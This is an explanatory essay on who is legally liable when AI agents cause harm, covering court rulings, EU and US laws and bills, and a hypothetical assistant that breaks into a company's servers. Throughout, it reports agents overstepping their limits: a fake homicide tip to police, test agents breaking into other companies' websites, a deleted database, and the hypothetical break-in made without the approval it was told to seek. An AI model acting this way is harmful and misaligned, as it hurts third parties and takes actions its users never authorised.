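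*Anthropic’s Claude AI Goes Rogue, Submits Fake Homicide Tip To Philadelphia Police* reports that Anthropic described the actions behind the tip as "unintended", while a US government task force referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. "Fraudulent" normally implies an intention to deceive, and there is little evidence of one. But the lack of intent does not excuse the company, because a driver who carelessly hits someone is responsible without having intended it.

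### How often this happens

Four cases cannot show how often agents do such things. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents carry out, how many of those gave them an opportunity to do harm, and how many ended badly. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet in tests, but dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate. One model can be involved in several incidents (one of the four attacked the same company's website in four separate runs), and many of the transcripts may come from tasks that offered no opportunity to do harm. The search could also have missed behaviour its designers didn't think to look for.

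The law professor in PhillyVoice uses an invented error rate to explain why the question matters. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a certain mistake once in 10,000 tasks, that mistake will happen about 100 times a day. Nobody has established the true rate.

Many cases probably go unreported. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations Claude attacked in those earlier tests detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. According to a report summarised by Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. A small business without Google's or Anthropic's records might never learn that an agent caused a problem, and if it did, it might prefer not to tell its customers.

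The cases that become public are also unusual. Crane's post had 4.5 million views, and several news stories about it mentioned the nine seconds in their headlines. An agent that enters the wrong figure in a spreadsheet attracts no such attention, and neither does one that stops and asks. The number of news stories also doesn't show how many incidents occurred, because many stories repeat the same account. The AI Incident Database has filed several stories about PocketOS under one incident, and at least one of them dates the deletion to April 25, although Crane's post from that day says it happened the previous afternoon.

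## What courts, statutes and legal proposals decide

Once an injured party knows whose agent did the damage, a court can order somebody to pay. The judge has to fit the system into existing law, but need not decide whether it has goals or could deserve blame. Courts, legislators and lawyers have mostly treated AI systems as part of what a business says, as delegates, or as products. The choice affects who can sue, whom they can sue and what they have to prove.

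Almost no court has ruled on an AI agent that did something as drastic as a break-in. The best-known decisions concern false statements. Most American rules written specifically for agents are still bills, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The business's own words

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02,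 made up of C$650.88 in compensation plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", when it is just a part of the airline's website. That phrase is the tribunal's paraphrase of the airline's argument, though later accounts, including one in The Business Times, attribute it to the airline.

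Moffatt had to prove more than a chatbot error, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless, although the airline had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision doesn't show how much testing would have been enough. The tribunal also didn't decide whether a disclaimer could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms without submitting them. In an email to other private-law scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

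The regional court in Munich, Germany, gave much fuller reasons in a judgment of May 28, 2026. Google's search engine had displayed AI summaries that called a publishing house dubious and linked it to firms that run subscription scams. The court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating most of these claims. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German law had long protected search engines. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a company that only lists other people's pages is liable once somebody has notified it of an obvious violation. But the Munich judges held Google directly responsible, for three reasons, according to PPC Land. First, the summaries used their own wording and structure. Second, they made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, the first of which did not mention the publishers. Third,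 if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked websites had never made the claims.

Google argued that users know they should check AI answers. The court thought that a casual reader may accept a complete answer without checking it, and added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. It also gave the summaries less protection as opinions because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express anyone's conviction, so a company may be liable for such statements.

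The ruling is not final, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal. Two of the publishers' claims failed. The court left open whether Google would have been liable without a warning, because the publishers had complained before they sued. Vetrugno sees the German courts converging and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the case because the summary was not false. The Federal Court of Justice can take up the question in an appeal from Hamm.

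Treating a system's output as the company's own words works well when a statement causes the harm. If Alice's assistant had wrongly told her that she had a place in the class, she could cite *Moffatt* against Y. The tribunal's point about websites doesn't cover a break-in, because a break-in is not a statement. One of the Munich court's reasons might cover it, namely that Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

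### A delegate

American lawyers usually consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* to determine when one party acts for another. It is a summary of case law, not a statute, but courts often follow it. It requires the principal to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent to consent. Consenting means taking on legal duties, such as loyalty to the principal. A program can produce words of agreement, but nobody could sue it for breaking its word. The *Restatement* therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026).

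Lawyers still expect courts to borrow from agency law when they decide what the people behind a program have authorised. One doctrine courts might use, according to Mondaq, is actual authority, which covers what the principal has expressly or implicitly allowed the agent to do. Alice authorised the assistant to book the class but told it to ask before doing anything high-impact, so the break-in went beyond its authority. Permission settings could count as express instructions, and a user who has repeatedly let an agent do something without objecting may have authorised it by implication. This could be a problem for the many Claude Code users who approve whole categories of commands in advance.

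Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Alice might owe the fee even if the assistant had booked the wrong class, provided the organisers reasonably took the booking to be hers. Z could not use this doctrine because it never relied on any appearance that Alice had approved a break-in.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. Suppose Alice reads the assistant's log the next morning, learns about the break-in and still goes to the class. Z might say that she has approved what the assistant did. She could answer that she accepted the booking but not the way the assistant got her card number. I find her answer more convincing, but she would be safer if she complained to Y before going to the class.

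A principal can sometimes avoid liability because a human agent exceeded their authority, and Alice's standing instruction would help her make that argument. Dickinson Wright thinks a company can't make the same argument about a program, because the program is only the company's tool. If so, Alice may not be able to either. But the *Restatement*'s rule is about the person who uses the program, and it isn't obvious who that is. Alice gave the assistant its task, while Y built most of it and offers it as a service.

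The law is clearer for ordinary contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that an "electronic agent" can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. The act calls the program an agent but gives it no rights or duties. Alice's booking would probably be valid under the act.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how agency law can apply to a company that supplies AI. Workday provides software that screens job applicants for employers. An applicant sued for discrimination, and the judge allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent is the company, which can take on duties and pay damages, although Mondaq at one point describes Workday's AI tools as the agent. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether Workday discriminated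 against anyone.

The same reasoning suggests that Y might be Alice's agent even though its assistant is not. Y would then owe her the care and loyalty that a human representative would. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill with a similar duty, the AI AGENT Act, on July 21, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Under the bill, AI agents would have a duty of loyalty to their users, and commercial use of the users' data would be restricted, according to a summary from his office (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Since a program cannot owe a duty, some company would have to. A duty of loyalty would protect Alice if Y's assistant steered her towards a gym that paid Y a commission, but it would do little for Z, because an assistant that breaks into a server to keep a customer's place in a class is already putting that customer first.

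### A product

Liability for defective products is often strict, so someone injured by an exploding kettle does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Whether the same applies to software used to be uncertain in Europe, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly includes software. It covers products that a company puts on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, so as of early December no court has applied it.

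Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release, which was Matthias's main worry about machines like his lift. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by software updates under its control.

The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant has shown it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. An injured person would therefore not have to find out which part of a model's training led to an accident. A company's terms of service cannot exclude its liability to the people its product injures.

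A manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive also doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This may exempt volunteers who write agent software, but a company that builds the software into its own product would still be liable.

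The law in the United States is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

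Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes a bill that would divide liability between developers and deployers. Developers could be liable for a defective design if the claimant proves that a reasonable alternative was feasible. They could also be liable for failing to warn users or breaking an express promise, and in some cases could be strictly liable. Deployers would be liable mainly for substantially modifying a system without permission or deliberately misusing it. They could ask to leave the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach.

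This division might suit a shop that puts someone else's chatbot on its website. It is harder to apply to Y, which did not train the model but built most of the scaffold. If Y counted only as a deployer, it might avoid liability for leaving out the approval step, even though Y made that decision and the model's developer could not have made it for Y.

### Blaming the AI, the tool's user or the customer

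California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, limits the defences available when an AI system has allegedly caused harm. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still use any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far somebody else was at fault.

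Under this statute, Y could not argue in a California court that the assistant had acted on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected a break-in, or that the developer was more to blame. The foreseeability argument may be hard to distinguish from the forbidden one, because the best evidence that Y couldn't foresee the break-in is that the assistant came up with it by itself. Presumably Y could use that evidence to show that it had taken enough care, but not to argue that care was irrelevant.

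The statute also doesn't make anyone liable. Z would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong, so the responsibility gap could remain if nobody had been careless. The statute covers anyone who "used" the AI, so Alice could not blame the assistant's autonomy either.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, promised in a speech on September 25, 2026, to resist the idea that agents "break loose" with desires of their own, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that the man who wielded the hammer should suffer the consequences.

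Ferguson also said that audit trails often show that the agents were following instructions. This is only partly true of the 2026 incidents. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a task that Anthropic had set, but nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about instructions, because the man with the hammer is liable even if he was only careless.

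Taken literally, a rule that blames whoever instructed the tool would also blame Alice, the only person who gave the assistant a task that night. Ferguson probably did not mean this, since he was talking about AI companies and their own tests. But in 2024 he objected when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of a writing tool, because customers could use the tool to produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes this history and reports that the FTC is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The speech has no legal force, and Ferguson wants to use existing law before anyone writes new rules.

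AI companies are trying to shift liability to others by contract. Dickinson Wright describes a large provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Y's notice to Alice has the same purpose. If Y had accepted such terms from the model's developer, it might have to pay Z and then be unable to recover anything from the developer, even if the developer had trained the model badly.

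Such terms bind only the parties who agreed to them. Z and the people whose documents leaked never accepted Y's terms, so the terms don't limit whom they can sue. Y may not be able to fully enforce the terms even against Alice. Mondaq expects courts to look closely at a disclaimer from a party that designed or controlled the agent, and the AI LEAD Act would make some waivers unenforceable.

### Hacking laws and intent

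A person who broke into Z's servers would have committed a crime. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and it allows victims who lose at least $5,000 to sue. But Alice and Y did not intend to access Z's servers, and the assistant is not a person who can commit a crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that hacking laws are badly suited to such cases, Zweifel-Keegan reports.

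A court can look for the intent of whoever wrote the program. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that The Business Times summarises, a trading program made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate after a glitch. The court considered what the programmer had intended instead of the strange result. This made sense because the program always did exactly what its rules required, so the programmer's thoughts explained its behaviour. Nobody at Y or the developer had thought about Z's servers, so a court using the same method would find no intent behind the break-in, even though the assistant had written out a plan for it.

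Alternatively, a court could treat the assistant's intention as Y's. It could even apply Ward and colleagues' test, but the result might depend on how an expert modelled the events. It would also be strange to convict a company of an intentional crime because of a plan none of its employees knew about. Such an intention seems more useful as evidence of what the company should have discovered in testing.

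The third possibility is to stop requiring intent. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy took this approach in their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on October 1, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Since most capable models can find weaknesses in software, nearly every large developer would have reason to know this, so trials would mostly be about whether the precautions were reasonable.

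Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage by hacking. This wording seems to require a court to decide whether a program was reckless. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as saying that users would be liable if they recklessly deployed an agent. A court would then have to decide whether a person was reckless, which is much easier. Alice told her assistant to ask first, so she would face little risk of liability under Hawley's version.

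Victims and officials are going to court without waiting for Congress to act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Both cases were pending in November 2026, according to Dickinson Wright.

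Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, focuses on developers. Its three sponsors in the House of Representatives published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The break-in at Z fits this description almost exactly. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

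| Proposal in Congress | Who could be liable, and for what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for defective AI products; deployers, mainly for modifying or misusing them | Introduced in September 2025, not law |
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of agents, presumably, for disloyalty to users | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, for hacking by agents | Announced in October 2026, not law |
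| SAFE AI Act | Developers, for unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports some support in both parties for new AI rules, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain while the president belongs to the other party.

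### Dogs, wolves and corporations

Some scholars think that the law already has better models for AI than hacking statutes. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard take theirs from medieval English animal law. As Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains, they classify a system by how dangerous it is and by whether someone can be held accountable for it:

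| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that advises businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without supervision |

Owners would be liable for what their Pomeranians and pit bulls do, and pit bulls would face stricter regulation. People would mostly tolerate foxes, and regulators would keep wolves away from anything they could damage.

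The comparison with animals is useful because it separates how dangerous a system is from who owns it, but someone has to classify the system before it causes harm. Alice's assistant seemed harmless until midnight. English common law had the same difficulty with dogs, and traditionally made an owner liable without further fault if he knew that his particular dog tended to attack people. A similar rule might work better for AI models, because testing one copy of a model provides evidence about every other copy, while one dog's temper is poor evidence about another's. Under such a rule, a developer whose model broke into servers in 60% of its tests would be treated like an owner who knows that his dog attacks people.

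Harvard Magazine describes the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario. This seems wrong to me, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which ran the test and later acknowledged what the agents had done. They were more like a pit bull that slips its lead, which still has an owner. If losing control of an agent were enough to make it a wolf, the most careless owners would have the best chance of escaping liability.

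Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags", standardised data that identify an agent's owner and what it has permission to do. With such a tag, Hugging Face would have known whom to call, and Scott Shambaugh would have known who was running the agent that attacked him. But an agent may be able to remove its own tag, and an operator who wants to stay anonymous won't attach one. Tags would therefore work best if websites refused agents that lacked them.

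Weinstock proposes corporate-style liability for agents that nobody can trace to a person. This would require some form of legal personhood, as companies have. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

The best argument for personhood is that it lets victims sue the AI system itself when they can't find an owner. If the system had earned money, a court could take that money to compensate them. Arbel and colleagues would add that penalties might deter an AI system with stable goals, even if no human fully controlled it.

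Legal personhood for agents has several problems. Most agents own nothing, so a judgment against one would be worthless unless the law also required it to have money or insurance. But the law could require the owner to buy that insurance without making the agent a person. Companies might also use personhood to protect themselves. Corporate law shields shareholders from some of a corporation's debts, and Y could likewise put each assistant into a separate legal person that owns only a few dollars. A court can ignore a corporate structure that someone has abused, but victims would first have to pay lawyers to persuade it.

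I think the case against personhood is stronger for agents like Alice's, because everyone knows Y offers the assistant and personhood would only give Y someone else to blame. The case is weaker for an agent that has money and no owner. Even then, victims might do better with the industry-funded insurance pools Weinstock also mentions, since a pool can pay them even if the agent has no money left.

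### Who would pay for the class booking

Z could first sue Y for negligence. The Singapore working group that devised the case treated it mainly as a negligence claim, according to The Business Times. Z would have to show that Y owed it a duty of care, that Y breached that duty, and that the breach caused the loss. A duty normally requires some connection between the parties, and the model's developer had never heard of Z. Y's connection is closer, because Y built an assistant that opens customers' documents wherever they are stored.

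The working group also doubted whether anyone could have foreseen the break-in. A defendant has to foresee only the general kind of harm, so a bank that uses a trading agent can foresee losses without foreseeing the particular glitch. But a cyberattack is a very different kind of harm from a mistaken booking. This argument has weakened since the group published its paper in May 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents broke into other companies' systems. A deployer that releases a similar assistant today would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

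To prove causation, Z would need Y's logs and perhaps the developer's training data. If Z obtained them and could show that reasonable tests or a block on unfamiliar sites would have prevented the break-in, Y would pay. The developer might have to pay part if it had known about the danger and kept quiet. If everyone had been careful, Z and the people whose documents leaked would bear their own losses.

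Z could also argue by analogy with employment. An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless, and sometimes even if it had forbidden the act. In an English case of 1862, a bus company was liable when one of its drivers obstructed a rival bus, although it had told its drivers not to. If the assistant were like an employee, Alice might therefore have to pay for the break-in despite her instruction.

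That would be a bad result, because the reasons for making employers pay do not apply to her. Employers choose and train their staff, profit from their work, and can buy insurance against their mistakes. Y does most of these things for the assistant, so the analogy supports making Y pay. Courts do not have to accept the analogy, since the assistant is neither a legal person nor an employee.

Product liability would give the victims very little in this case, although it looks like the most generous route. Suppose that Y had first offered its assistant in the European Union after December 9, 2026, and that a court found it defective. Y would be liable without proof of carelessness, and so might the developer if the model was a defective component. But the directive compensates only natural persons, so Z would get nothing. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage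 to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data, such as family photographs, but not a data leak or money lost to identity theft. Someone whose bank account a thief had emptied would have to sue for negligence or under data protection law.

The SAFE AI Act might fill this gap by making the developer liable to third parties, and other strict liability rules could make Y liable to them. The Business Times makes the familiar objection that a company that pays regardless of fault has no reason to test its agent properly. I think this overstates the problem, because a company that tests well will have fewer break-ins to pay for, so careful testing still saves it money. But the incentive works only on a party that can reduce the risk, and Alice could do much less to reduce it than Y could.
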